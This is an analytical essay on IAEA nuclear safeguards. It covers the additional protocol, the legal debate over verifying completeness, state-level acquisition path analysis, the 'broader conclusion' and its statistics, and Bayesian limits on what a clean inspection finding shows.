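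A state that accepts the protocol tells the Agency about every stage of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and gives it access to them. The state also reports research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and collect environmental samples outside declared locations. At a site like Nyongbyon, they could ask to see the building with the hidden storey without first requesting a special inspection. Information on equipment could lead them to a programme like Iraq's, which might never appear in the accounts of declared uranium.

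These powers made the evidence harder to summarise. Blix pointed out that the Agency had based much of its earlier assessment on numbers, and that the new measures required more judgement.

### Did the Agency always have the authority to check completeness?

No state has to accept the additional protocol, so it matters what the Agency may do without one, and lawyers disagree about that. The main text in the dispute is INFCIRC/153, the model that member states negotiated in 1970 and 1971 for all comprehensive agreements.

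Laura Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, argues that the duty to check completeness was there from the start. She handled safeguards law at the Agency for most of the period from 1985 to 2013. She also co-wrote the paper by Hibbs and colleagues, so the view both papers share, that the earlier focus on declared material was only a habit, should not count as two independent opinions. Her best evidence is paragraph 2, which gives the Agency the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state. During the negotiations, one government proposed that safeguards should concern "solely" the material that a state had reported, and the drafters rejected this. Rockwood also notes that the Board made its decisions on South Africa and North Korea before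 anyone had planned an additional protocol.

Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, takes the opposing view in Arms Control Law's *The New IAEA State Level Safeguards Approach Report* (2013). He asks why states needed to sign another treaty before the Agency could investigate completeness if it already had full authority to do so. He dismisses the Agency's phrase for the protocol, "complementary legal authority", as a way of avoiding the question. He relies on David Fischer's history of the IAEA, which the Agency itself published. Fischer describes the 1971 system as largely an audit of the state's accounts, and writes that the protocol "will provide the legal authority" for several measures beyond it.

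The wording of INFCIRC/153 also gives this side some support. Under paragraph 2, the Agency applies safeguards "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", and those terms limit routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. One could argue that if the drafters had wanted the Agency to search for undeclared plants, they would have given it better means to do so.

But they did provide one means, the special inspection, which can take inspectors to other locations. Replying to Joyner's post, a reader named Marianne pointed out that Fischer himself says the Board "reaffirmed" the right to conduct special inspections at undeclared locations, and that nobody can reaffirm a right that does not exist. Special inspections are a weak tool, though. The Agency normally needs the state's agreement on where to go. If the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, the state must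 grant it without delay. North Korea refused even after such a decision, and the Board could only report the refusal to the Security Council.

Joyner's argument shows that the Agency needed new authority for particular kinds of access, but not that its task had been limited to declared material. The Agency could have had a duty to look beyond declared material without adequate powers to do so, which is how Rockwood explains the protocol. The rejected proposal is also hard to reconcile with Joyner's reading. His account of the history is stronger. Rockwood writes that before 1991 the conventional belief was that the Agency's authority covered only what states had declared, although she calls that belief ill-founded. For some twenty years, then, the Agency and its members behaved much as Joyner would expect.

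The dispute resumed in 2012, when Russia challenged the Agency's plans to assess each state as a whole. Some governments have since argued that the Board's earlier decisions concerned individual countries, or were chairman's summaries rather than formal decisions. Rockwood answers that all comprehensive agreements are substantively the same, and that the Board has acted through such summaries even in cases of non-compliance. Other critics accept that the Agency may follow up signs of undeclared material but deny that it may look for them. Rockwood responds with a story Blix told in 1995 about someone who looks for a lost key under a street lamp only because the light is better there.

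The Board has consistently acted on Rockwood's reading since 1991. The Agency looks for signs of undeclared material in every state with a comprehensive agreement, whether or not the state has accepted the protocol, and asks for explanations when it finds any. Under the Board's practice, a state without the protocol has to answer, although on Joyner's reading it could refuse to discuss material it had never declared.

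## How does the IAEA assess a state as a whole?

The IAEA decides where in a country to look by starting with how that state could obtain material for a weapon. If one route requires a secret plant for separating plutonium, staff can look for the equipment and expertise the plant would need and the waste it would produce.

The state-level concept is the Agency's term for considering all of a state's nuclear activities together. A state-level approach is its written plan for one state. Before the Agency had such plans, it relied on the Safeguards Criteria, checklists from the late 1980s that set how often inspectors should visit each type of facility and what they should do there. As the IAEA admitted in 2014, these checklists listed the activities but not their purpose, so staff concentrated on completing them. The Criteria were also based on the assumption that any state might have everything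 else it needed to make a bomb. A state with one reactor and no other nuclear industry could therefore expect the same inspections at that reactor as a state with decades of experience handling plutonium.

### From three objectives to a yearly plan

Planning for every state with a comprehensive agreement starts from the same three general objectives: to detect diversion, undeclared production at declared places, and anything undeclared elsewhere. The IAEA set out in 2013 how it gets from these objectives to a plan:

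1. Staff list all the technically plausible routes by which the state could acquire weapons-usable material. This is acquisition path analysis.
2. They break each route into steps and set a technical objective for each step, such as detecting undeclared reprocessing.
3. They rank the objectives and choose measures to meet them, if possible more than one for each. The result is the state-level approach.
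4. Each year, they draw up an implementation plan of inspections and of work at headquarters.
5. They check whether each activity took place and met its objective, follow up anything that does not fit, and draw the yearly conclusion.

The analysis ends once the state has the material, so it does not cover building the weapon. Nor does it cover the state's intentions. If the Agency lists a route for Canada or Japan, this means only that the route is technically possible there.

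Staff give an objective more priority if the state has the skills for that step, or if the material involved is close to weapons-usable. They also consider how many routes the step belongs to. Reprocessing is part of nearly every route to plutonium, so a measure that detects it covers many routes. Staff also weigh how effectively the Agency can address the objective, so presumably a step that inspectors can detect well gets more of their effort. This saves money, but inspectors could miss activity that is harder to detect, like the man in Blix's story who looks for his key under the street lamp.

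The plan also depends on whether the Agency has already drawn the broader conclusion for the state. If it hasn't, the plan covers every objective on every plausible route each year, and the old Criteria still largely determine how much inspectors do at declared facilities. If it has, the plan covers only selected objectives on selected routes each year, and inspectors generally do less in the field. This is a sensible use of inspectors if the conclusion was right, but a mistaken conclusion also leads to fewer checks on the state, although the Agency reconsiders the conclusion every year.

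### A route through a conversion plant

The IAEA illustrates the method with a state that has declared a research reactor and a uranium conversion plant, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another. On one possible route, the state diverts uranium from the conversion plant and makes it into targets for the reactor at an undeclared workshop. It irradiates the targets in the declared reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and then separates the plutonium at an undeclared reprocessing plant.

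The Agency sets an objective for each of these steps but does not match measures to them. The measures in the table are inferred from its examples of similar routes and from its usual methods at declared facilities.

| Step | General objective | What could detect it | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting uranium from the conversion plant | Detect diversion of declared material | Material accountancy, inspections | A shortfall, if it is larger than measurement error explains |
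| Making targets at a secret workshop | Detect undeclared activities anywhere | Trade and research information, satellite images, visits, environmental samples | Indirect, until inspectors reach the workshop |
| Irradiating targets in the declared reactor | Detect undeclared production at declared places | Inspections, cameras, operating records, checks against the declared design | The targets themselves, or records that do not match |
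| Separating plutonium at a secret plant | Detect undeclared activities anywhere | The same as for the workshop, plus samples from research institutions | Indirect, until inspectors reach the plant |

The conversion plant has a declared stock, so inspectors can draw up a material balance. The significant quantity for this kind of uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Suppose the plant processes 1,000 tonnes a year and the balance has an uncertainty of 0.3%, or 3 tonnes. Inspectors would then have about a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 10 tonnes, by the rule of 3.3 standard deviations. At a plant three times the size with the same percentage uncertainty, the chance would be only about 30%.

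At the reactor, the state has to move the targets in and out through a building that inspectors visit and cameras can monitor. The operator could insert them between visits and falsify the records, but would also have to keep the cameras from revealing this.

The secret workshop and the reprocessing plant are harder to detect because the Agency has no declared stock to check and no known building to watch. The workshop may look like any other metalworking shop. A reprocessing plant is easier to recognise because it needs heavy shielding, remote-handling equipment and somewhere to put its radioactive waste. Even so, inspectors would normally need a clue, such as an equipment order or a scientific paper, before they went there.

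The state has to escape detection at every step, which helps the Agency. Suppose, for illustration, that the Agency has a 50% chance of detecting the diversion, a 50% chance of detecting the misuse of the reactor, and a 10% chance of finding each of the two secret places. If the chances are independent, the probability that the state escapes detection is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 20%. The Agency then has about an 80% chance of detecting at least one step, and would still have a 75% chance if it could not find either secret place.

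If the state mines its own uranium in secret and irradiates it in a secret reactor, all four steps are undeclared. With a 10% chance of detection at each step, the Agency's overall chance of detection falls to about 34%. This figure assumes that the chances are independent, which they would not be in practice, because one defector could reveal the whole programme. But a state that keeps its weapons programme entirely apart from its declared facilities, as Iraq largely did, avoids the checks that the Agency performs best.

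### What the additional protocol adds

The additional protocol matters most for the secret steps. Its model text normally requires 24 hours' notice for a visit, known as complementary access, but only two hours if inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. In the conversion-plant case, inspectors at the reactor could ask to see a laboratory next door at two hours' notice, which would leave little time to dismantle anything. The protocol also gives them access to places that manufacture or import sensitive equipment, so they could check where a declared shipment went.

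Environmental sampling lets inspectors learn what people did in a building before the visit. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories analyse the particles it picks up. Enrichment and irradiation change the mix of isotopes, so any particles that remain can point to an undeclared process. The IAEA uses computer models to compare the results with the state's declared activities. If the results do not match, staff first check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from elsewhere, and then raise the matter with the state.

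In 2013 the IAEA suggested that inspectors look for undeclared reprocessing in a state that has only a reactor by taking samples at research institutions. Research institutions are a good place to start because a state would probably practise on a small scale in a laboratory before building a plant.

Under the protocol, the Agency's right to take samples is weaker at places the state has not declared. The Agency may name any location, but a state that is unable to give access there only has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency at a nearby location or by other means. The Agency also depends on the information it has collected to know which location to name.

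### Three sources of information

The Agency gets its information from the state, from its own activities, from open sources and from third parties. The IAEA reported in 2014 that states sent it about 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports and about 2,100 declarations under additional protocols each year. The Agency's own activities produce measurements, samples, camera recordings and the results of headquarters work. Open sources include scientific papers, patents, trade statistics, company websites and satellite images. The Agency had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers of these images. Third parties are mostly other governments, which may pass on intelligence or tell the Agency about exports they have refused.

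These sources are most useful in combination. A satellite image may show a building that is missing from the state's site map, or a scientific paper may describe an experiment with material that the state never reported. Some radiotherapy machines are shielded with depleted uranium, so staff compare a state's declared stock of depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centres. If a state has such machines but has declared no depleted uranium, its declaration is probably incomplete, although a hospital's oversight is a more likely explanation than a weapons programme.

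The Agency has much less information to compare in a state with almost no nuclear activity and no additional protocol. Such a state sends few reports and receives few inspectors, if any, so staff depend more on what other countries report exporting to it.

### The state evaluation groups

The Agency has a state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement. A country officer leads the group, which is made up of safeguards staff with expertise in that state's type of nuclear industry. The group puts the information together and looks for inconsistencies. It also analyses the acquisition paths, writes the state-level approach and the yearly plan, and records its findings in a state evaluation report.

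The division responsible for the state reviews the report, and the division's director must approve it. A departmental committee then examines it, while a separate section that evaluates the effectiveness of safeguards checks its quality. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the conclusions for all states to the Board. After considering the Director General's report, the Board authorises publication of the yearly Safeguards Statement.

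This procedure should catch careless work and keep one country officer's opinion from deciding the outcome. But the reviewers all work for the Agency's Secretariat, and the same group plans the work and evaluates the results. The Agency discusses relevant parts of a state-level approach with the state concerned but treats the document as internal. Other governments therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which was a problem when some began to question how the Agency treats different states.

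### Six factors that may differ between states

The Agency allows six factors to influence how it plans and carries out safeguards in a state. The IAEA calls the list exhaustive:

1. The type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion that the Agency has drawn.
2. The state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities.
3. The technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that accounts for nuclear material.
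4. The Agency's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections.
5. The nature and scope of cooperation between the state and the Agency.
6. The Agency's experience of applying safeguards in the state.

The state's nuclear industry and capabilities determine which acquisition paths are plausible. If its accounting authority is good enough, inspectors may be able to share equipment or use national inspection data. The Agency also considers its experience in the state, including ordinary problems, such as power cuts that affect cameras or delays in shipping samples, and the number of unresolved anomalies.

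Cooperation is the most contentious of the six factors. It covers whether the state submits reports on time, whether it gives inspectors access and visas, and how it responds to questions. The Agency also considers its own cooperation, such as whether it gives the state inspection results on time. It uses this factor to decide where to focus its checks and how often and how intensively to carry them out.

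### The dispute of 2012 to 2015

From 2012, Russia and several other governments objected to these plans. They feared that the Agency would discriminate between states with the same legal obligations, rely on intelligence from their rivals, and replace fixed rules with the subjective judgement of its staff. Under the old Criteria, a government could look up how many inspections a reactor should receive, which was no longer possible once the number depended partly on how the Agency assessed the state's capabilities and cooperation.

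In September 2012 the General Conference asked the Director General to explain the concept. His 2013 report did not satisfy the critics, so the Secretariat held six technical meetings, collected 18 written responses from member states and issued the much longer IAEA document of August 2014.

The Secretariat answered the charge of discrimination by saying that it would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and that different results would reflect objective differences between states. It also denied that it aimed to shift inspections from one group of states to another. Per unit of material, the Agency was already spending at least 15 times as much on states with a comprehensive agreement and no additional protocol as on states that then had a state-level approach. The 55 states in the first group held 2% of the material under safeguards and accounted for more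 than 20% of the safeguards budget, while the 53 states in the second group held 75% of the material and accounted for about 50% of the budget.

The states without a protocol were still under the old Criteria, so the new concept had not penalized them with higher costs for declining a voluntary protocol. The group also included Iran, and a small facility needs visits however little material it holds. Still, the figures show that a state benefits in practice from accepting the protocol and obtaining the broader conclusion.

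On intelligence, the Secretariat answered that the concept introduced no new kind of information and that third parties supplied only a very small part of the total. The small quantity is not very reassuring, since a few satellite pictures were enough to show the Agency where to request access in North Korea. The Secretariat's better argument was that its staff check such information and always approach the state concerned first when following up. It reported that some third-party information had proved accurate and some had lacked credibility. This suggests that staff reject bad tips, but governments cannot judge how reliably they do so without seeing the cases.

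The Secretariat answered the complaint about subjective judgement by insisting that the six factors are factual, exclude political considerations and are not used to grade states. This is convincing for a factor such as remote monitoring, which a state either allows or does not, but less so for cooperation. Staff can count late reports, but they need judgement to decide whether a state has been responsive to a difficult question or is stalling. The critics were right that the method involves judgement. However, the fixed Criteria required little mainly because they dealt with declared facilities, and inspectors cannot look for a secret plant by following a timetable.

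In September 2014 the General Conference reached a compromise by welcoming the Secretariat's clarifications and assurances, and it repeated this position in 2015. The Agency could continue with the concept within the limits of those assurances. The concept would create no new rights or obligations, and each approach would stay within the state's own agreement. The Agency would consult the state, especially about work in the field, and would not use the concept to obtain access that only an additional protocol provides. The Secretariat had asked the Board only to take note of its document, so governments could accept the compromise without endorsing a concept they disliked.

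The compromise lasted, and the 2024 resolution still welcomed the clarifications made in 2014. In September 2026, however, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, citing Russia's mission in Vienna, reported that the General Conference had failed to agree on any of its five customary resolutions, which normally include guidance on safeguards. The mission did not connect the failure with the state-level concept. The Agency can continue to apply safeguards without a new resolution each year because its authority to do so comes from its agreements with states.

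### How the Agency revised acquisition path analysis

After several years of experience, the Agency decided that its groups needed to analyse paths more consistently. It started a project in 2019, completed it in 2023 and finalised the new internal procedure in 2024. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the procedure, which for now applies to states with the broader conclusion. The Agency is adapting it for other states with comprehensive agreements.

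Staff now estimate how long a state would need to complete each path. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped them define a model secret facility. The model includes standard times for processing one significant quantity and a list of the equipment, knowledge and industry a state would need to build and run the facility. Staff also estimate how long it would take to misuse a declared facility, based on its technical features.

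They then classify each path as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). In the conversion-plant example, a state whose scientists already work with irradiated fuel might need less than two years, while a state with no such experience might need more than five. Shorter paths and paths with more sensitive material or processes get higher detection goals. To reach the goal for a path, staff set a performance target for detecting each step and choose the type and number of checks accordingly.

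This partly answers the complaint about subjectivity. Two groups with the same facts about two states should now arrive at similar plans. The IAEA describes the results so far as consistent and reproducible, but it has not published the targets that would let others test that claim.

The Agency also sets targets for undeclared steps and pursues them through complementary access and work at headquarters. For example, staff periodically reassess whether the state could develop enrichment or reprocessing. The target may specify how often they do this, which is easier to fulfil and verify than a promised probability of finding a secret plant.

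By 30 June 2025, the Agency had written or updated approaches under the new procedure for 45 states, all with the broader conclusion. More states have an approach of some kind, since 53 already had one in 2014. In almost all of the 45, the expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. The project therefore mainly redistributed effort, and the Agency had intended to stay within its existing resources.

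Even with better standardisation, estimates of path length can be wrong if a state has secret facilities. If staff assume that a state would first need to build a reprocessing plant, they may classify a path as long term and assign less effort to it. A state that has already built the plant in secret could complete the path much sooner. The Agency would then check least often on a path that the state had nearly finished, unless staff found signs of the plant by other means.

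## What does the broader conclusion say, and how does a state obtain it?

For most states, the Agency publishes the result of each year's inspections and evaluation as a single sentence. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (IAEA, 2015), the yearly report that contains the Safeguards Statement, the Agency drew the narrower conclusion, that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", for 107 states. It drew the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", for another 65. The Agency still uses this wording.

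### "Declared" and "all"

A state can receive the narrower conclusion even when the IAEA suspects that it failed to declare a nuclear facility, as happened with Syria. The IAEA considered it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour had been a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. In 2014 the Director General again asked Syria to cooperate, but Syria did not respond. In the report describing this, the Agency also concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. The two statements are compatible because the narrower conclusion covers only declared material.

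Syria received the same formula as Brazil and Malaysia, although inspectors had not checked the stock at its small declared reactor in Damascus that year. The Agency had postponed the visit because of the security situation and the small amount of material there, and it drew its conclusion from information from Syria and other sources.

The narrower conclusion does not imply suspicion either. If the Agency found signs of undeclared material in a state without an additional protocol, it would have to mention them in its Statement.

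The broader conclusion also covers any material the state may not have declared. The IAEA treats it as equivalent to a finding that the state's declarations are correct and complete, but the two aren't strictly equivalent. If a university forgot to report a jar of uranium salts in a chemistry storeroom, the state's declaration would be incomplete, but all its nuclear material would still be in peaceful use.

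The Agency does not claim to have ruled out every such jar. It draws the broader conclusion if it has found no indication that "in its judgement, would give rise to a proliferation concern". A forgotten jar, or a hospital's unreported depleted uranium, would probably not prevent that conclusion once the state had explained and declared it. In practice, the broader conclusion means the Agency believes the state has no undeclared material or activities that matter for weapons.

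The broader conclusion may not cover all of a state's territory. For 2014, the conclusion on Denmark left out Greenland, which has its own agreements and was still under evaluation. The conclusion on the Netherlands left out Aruba and the other Caribbean parts of the kingdom, where no additional protocol was in force.

The conclusion is also limited to one year. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it was among the 65 states that received the conclusion for 2014, because the Agency was reporting on the material South Africa had that year.

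### From the finding to the conclusion

The Agency infers the broader conclusion from finding no indication of diversion and no indication of undeclared material or activities. For the narrower conclusion, it reports only that it found no indication of diversion.

The Agency explained in its report for 1999, which Hibbs and colleagues quote, that it can draw the broader conclusion only after concluding that no declared material has been diverted. A state whose declared stock is in doubt therefore cannot receive the broader conclusion, however convincing the evidence that it has no secret plants.

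The Agency can get from "no indication of undeclared material" to "all material remained in peaceful activities" only by assuming that a secret programme would leave traces, such as particles on a wall or an odd purchase abroad. It must also assume that those traces would reach it, since it can evaluate only the information available to it, and that its staff would recognise them and not accept a false explanation from the state.

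The Agency's main test is whether the state's declared nuclear programme is consistent with inspection results and everything else the Agency knows. This test works well against a state that secretly uses its declared plants or buys equipment its declared programme does not need. It works less well against a separate programme like Iraq's, which need not make the declared one look inconsistent.

### The conditions

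The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only if a state meets the legal condition and the Agency has completed its own work:

1. The state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force.
2. The Agency has verified the state's declarations and evaluated all the relevant information available to it. This includes the design of facilities, accounting reports, declarations under the protocol, inspection results and information from other sources.
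3. Inspectors have carried out complementary access "as necessary".
4. The Agency has addressed every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency that it found.

An outsider can check only whether the agreements are in force. The Agency decides how much access is necessary and when it has addressed an anomaly. A state can speed up the process by sending its declarations on time, admitting inspectors and answering questions, but it cannot decide when the evaluation is complete.

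Complementary access is important but relatively uncommon. Inspectors carried out 78 complementary access visits worldwide in 2014, compared with 2,114 inspections and 618 checks of facility designs. At the end of that year, 124 states had an additional protocol in force, so at least 46 had no complementary access during the year. This may be reasonable for a country like Monaco or Palau, but in many cases the broader conclusion depends mainly on desk work in Vienna and on visits from earlier years.

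The Agency has also changed what it requires before drawing the broader conclusion. It drew that conclusion for Jordan for 2014, although Jordan still had a small quantities protocol in its original form. The original text suspends a state's duty to send an initial report on all its nuclear material and, as the Agency has since explained, the Agency's right to verify in that state. Jordan's additional protocol gave inspectors some access, and Jordan met the legal condition because its safeguards agreement and additional protocol were both in force. Today the Agency would not draw even the narrower conclusion for a state whose small quantities protocol still has the original text.

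The Agency draws the broader conclusion afresh each year and can decline to renew it, as it has for Ukraine, which was among the 65 states that had it in 2014. A year without the conclusion may mean only that inspectors could no longer do enough work to support it, and does not mean that the earlier ones were wrong.

### The first cases and the waiting time

The Agency first reported on undeclared material in this way for 1999. According to Hibbs and colleagues, it wrote that it had completed its evaluation of two states and found no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities in either. The same report was the first to contain the term "broader conclusion". The Board had approved the model for additional protocols only in May 1997, so neither state can have waited more than about two and a half years for this conclusion.

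Other states have waited much longer. Morocco already had its protocol in force in 2014, when the Agency listed it among the states still under evaluation. It waited at least ten years for its first broader conclusion, which was for 2024 and which the IAEA announced in 2025. The United Arab Emirates was on the same 2014 list. Its conclusion for 2025 was its fourth in a row, according to Rasheed's *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* in Gulf News, so its first was for 2022, after a wait of at least eight years.

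The size of a country's nuclear industry poorly predicts how long it waits for the broader conclusion. By 2014, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea had the conclusion despite having many reactors to evaluate, while Switzerland, with far fewer, was still waiting. Kazakhstan, a major uranium producer, received its first for 2014, as did Viet Nam. Among countries with little or no nuclear industry, Mali and Palau had the conclusion while Chad and Fiji did not.

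For every waiting state, the Agency reports that its evaluations "remained ongoing". In 2014 it used this phrase for Fiji and also for Iraq, where it had once missed an entire weapons programme. The phrase could mean that a small state has been slow to send its declarations, that the Agency has had other priorities, or that staff have found something they cannot explain. Governments that see only the Statement cannot tell which. The uniform wording protects states from unfounded suspicion, but after ten years governments learn almost nothing from "ongoing".

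### The totals

The table shows how many states received each conclusion. The figures for 2014 and 2024 come from the IAEA, and those for 2025 from the report by Sada El-Balad. The numbers of states with other types of agreement are the same in all three years.

| | 2014 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States under safeguards | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| States with both agreements in force | 118 | 137 | 138 |
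| Broader conclusion | 65 | 75 | 75 |
| Narrower conclusion, with a protocol in force and the evaluation still ongoing | 53 | 61 | 63 |
| Narrower conclusion, without a protocol | 54 | 31 | 32 |
| No conclusion, because of the original small quantities protocol | 0 | 15 | 11 |
| Conclusion under another type of agreement | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The conclusions in the last column add up to 189. The remaining state is Iran. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement by four governments published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), notes that the Agency could draw no conclusion about the declared Iranian material it had been unable to verify. In 2024, Kyrgyzstan was the only one of the 137 states with both agreements to receive no conclusion. It gave up the original text of its small quantities protocol in 2025 and so moved into the group still under evaluation.

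Between 2014 and 2025, the number of states with both agreements rose by 20, the number with the broader conclusion by 10, and the number still under evaluation also by 10. The share of protocol states with the broader conclusion hardly changed, going from 55% to 54%. If the number with the broader conclusion kept growing by only ten every eleven years, it would take almost 70 years for all 63 states now under evaluation to obtain it.

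Many of the 63 states have little nuclear material, and the Agency has reported no indication of diversion in any of them, so the table is not a count of trustworthy and untrustworthy states. But more than half of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements now lack a conclusion on whether their declarations are complete, nearly three decades after the Board approved the protocol meant to make such conclusions possible.

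### What a state gains

The broader conclusion has some diplomatic value. Gulf News, for example, presented it as the Agency's "highest nuclear safeguards assurance". It also allows the Agency to apply integrated safeguards, which combine measures under both agreements and usually involve fewer routine inspections of declared material.

According to Hibbs and colleagues, the Agency sent the Board two reports on this arrangement in 2000, the year after the first two states qualified, and began using plans for whole states in 2001. It presented the full framework in February 2002. In these early plans, the old Safeguards Criteria still largely determined the work at declared facilities, with adjustments for states that had the broader conclusion.

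States with the broader conclusion do not always move to integrated safeguards at once. In 2014 the Agency applied integrated safeguards in 53 of the 65 states with the conclusion. The other 12 included Kazakhstan and Viet Nam, which had only just qualified, but also South Africa and Turkey, which had qualified earlier.

The IAEA also benefits, because inspectors it no longer needs at a well-understood power station can work elsewhere. The amount of material under safeguards grew by almost 3% in 2014, from about 188,500 to 193,500 significant quantities, and the IAEA complained that its budget had not kept pace. Needing fewer inspections gives the IAEA a financial reason to draw the conclusion, but the number of states with the conclusion has grown slowly, which suggests that the IAEA has not lowered its standards to save money.

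### Why confidence about hidden plants allows fewer inspections

The Agency can check declared material less often when it has found nothing undeclared, because a state cannot use most declared material in a weapon without further processing. The state would have to reprocess used fuel or enrich low-enriched uranium further, and if it has no declared plant for the job, it would need a secret one. Hibbs and colleagues explain that integrated safeguards are based on the premise that the Agency can relax its checks on declared material as it becomes more confident that the state has no such secret plants.

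Suppose a state removes used fuel from a storage pool the day after an inspection. The Agency estimates that it takes one to three months to turn such fuel into metal parts for a weapon if the reprocessing plant is ready. If inspectors return after three months, they will discover the loss at about the time the state finishes the parts, or up to two months later.

Now suppose that the Agency is confident there is no reprocessing plant, and that the state would need two years to build one. Inspectors who visit only once a year will still discover the loss at least a year before the state can use the plutonium. Three of the four yearly visits then add little, and the Agency can reasonably spend that time looking for signs of reprocessing.

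The longer interval is safe only if the Agency is right that there is no hidden plant. If the plant already exists, the state will have its parts after one to three months, and inspectors will discover the loss nine to eleven months after that.

The same applies to the number of items that inspectors check. In the store of 1,000 cans, checking nine cans instead of 29 lowers the chance of finding a dummy from over 90% to about 50%. If the Agency checked only nine because it trusted its broader conclusion, a state with an undetected plant would be about five times as likely to get away with the diversion. The Agency's failure to detect the plant would then also have made it less likely to detect the diversion.

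A state that plans to cheat therefore has a reason to seek the broader conclusion. But it first has to accept the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. A state that already has something to hide would be taking a large risk in return for fewer inspections. It would be less risky to obtain the conclusion honestly and start a secret programme later. The Agency would then have to notice the change during its yearly evaluation, with fewer inspectors in the country than before.

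Integrated safeguards do not end inspections, and a missing fuel assembly would be a reason to withhold the broader conclusion the following year. The case for relaxing the checks is strongest for natural uranium, low-enriched uranium and used fuel, which a state could not turn into a weapon without a large, conspicuous plant. With separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, the state would need only a workshop and, by the Agency's estimate, 7 to 10 days. A workshop is much easier to hide than a reprocessing plant, so even a well-founded broader conclusion gives the Agency little reason to visit such material less often.

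## How much confidence does a finding of nothing undeclared deserve?

How far the Agency can safely cut its inspections in a state with the broader conclusion depends on how likely that state is to have a hidden plant. The inspection results alone are not enough to estimate this, because it also depends on how likely a hidden plant was before the search and how often such a search would have found one.

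### What a clean search is worth

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 states hide a weapons programme and nobody knows which, so each state has a 10% chance of hiding one. An inspectorate searches all 1,000. It finds one hidden programme in five and never accuses an honest state. It therefore catches 20 violators and misses 80, and 980 states receive the finding "no indication of anything undeclared". For each of these, the chance of a hidden programme is 80 out of 980, or about 8%, which is only about two percentage points lower than before the search.

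This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If h is the chance of a hidden programme before the search and p is the detection probability, the chance after a clean search is

h(1 − p) / (h(1 − p) + 1 − h).

The table gives the result for three starting chances.

| Detection probability | Starting chance 1% | Starting chance 10% | Starting chance 50% |
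|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 8% | 44% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

An inspectorate could truthfully write "we found no indication" in all nine cases, although the remaining chance of a hidden programme ranges from one in a thousand to almost one in two. A low chance does not prove that the inspectors searched well. The chance is 0.8% for a state that nobody suspected after a poor search, but 9% for a heavily suspected state after an excellent one.

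The assumption that the inspectorate never accuses an honest state makes little difference to these figures. If it wrongly accused 5% of honest states, a clean finding in the original case would leave an 8.6% chance of undeclared activity instead of 8.2%. Accusations would become much less reliable, because 45 of the 65 accused states would be innocent. The Agency therefore has good reason to follow up an anomaly before reporting it.

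### Why repeated searches may add little

The Agency reconsiders its conclusion every year, which should increase confidence in it. If a search has only a 30% chance of finding a hidden programme, five independent searches have an 83% chance of finding it. Five clean years would then lower the chance of a hidden programme from 10% to about 2%.

Yearly searches are seldom independent, however. If a plant escaped notice last year because it is underground, because its equipment came from a supplier that nobody watches, or because analysts wrongly assumed that the state lacked the skills to build it, it will probably escape notice this year for the same reason. Suppose that the Agency's methods can never find half of all hidden programmes, and have a 60% chance each year of finding each of the others. The average chance of discovery in the first year is still 30%. But after five clean years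 the chance of a hidden programme is about 5%, not 2%, and another fifty clean years would barely lower it, because any programme still hidden would probably be one that the Agency's methods cannot find.

A new search method tests a finding of nothing undeclared better than another year of the old one. If the Agency buys a different kind of satellite image, or gains access to a laboratory it could not enter before, it may find a site that all its earlier searches missed.

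Old searches also lose value because a state can start a programme after them, so holding the broader conclusion for twenty years does not provide twenty years' worth of proof. If 1% of honest states started a programme each year, and the Agency had an independent 30% chance of finding each programme every year, the chance that a state had an undeclared programme would never settle below about 2.4%, however long its run of clean findings.

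### The missing detection probability

The formula requires a value for p, and the Agency states one only for its checks on declared material. Hibbs and colleagues asked what performance measure the Agency uses to evaluate its search for undeclared material. They observed that the documents on the state-level concept describe the measure for declared facilities but do not explain in detail how the evaluation groups limit error and bias in their assessments.

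Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, point out that a secret plant can be anywhere in a country and that signs of a secret import can turn up anywhere in the world. Nobody knows in advance which sign will matter. A search for undeclared activities has no known total to start from, unlike the sampling of cans in a store.

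Listner, of the German research centre at Jülich, presented the paper at an IAEA symposium in October 2014. He and his co-authors argued that the Agency should try to make an estimate anyway, because otherwise it cannot justify how it divides its budget between declared facilities and the search for hidden ones. They proposed four methods and openly acknowledged their weaknesses.

The simplest way to estimate the chance of detecting a hidden plant is to borrow the figure for declared facilities. If the Agency detects 90% of diversions at declared facilities when it applies all its measures, one assumes that it also detects 90% of hidden plants when it applies all its measures for finding them, and 45% when it applies half. The authors admit that such a number is practically impossible to validate, and using it amounts to assuming the detection rate one set out to estimate.

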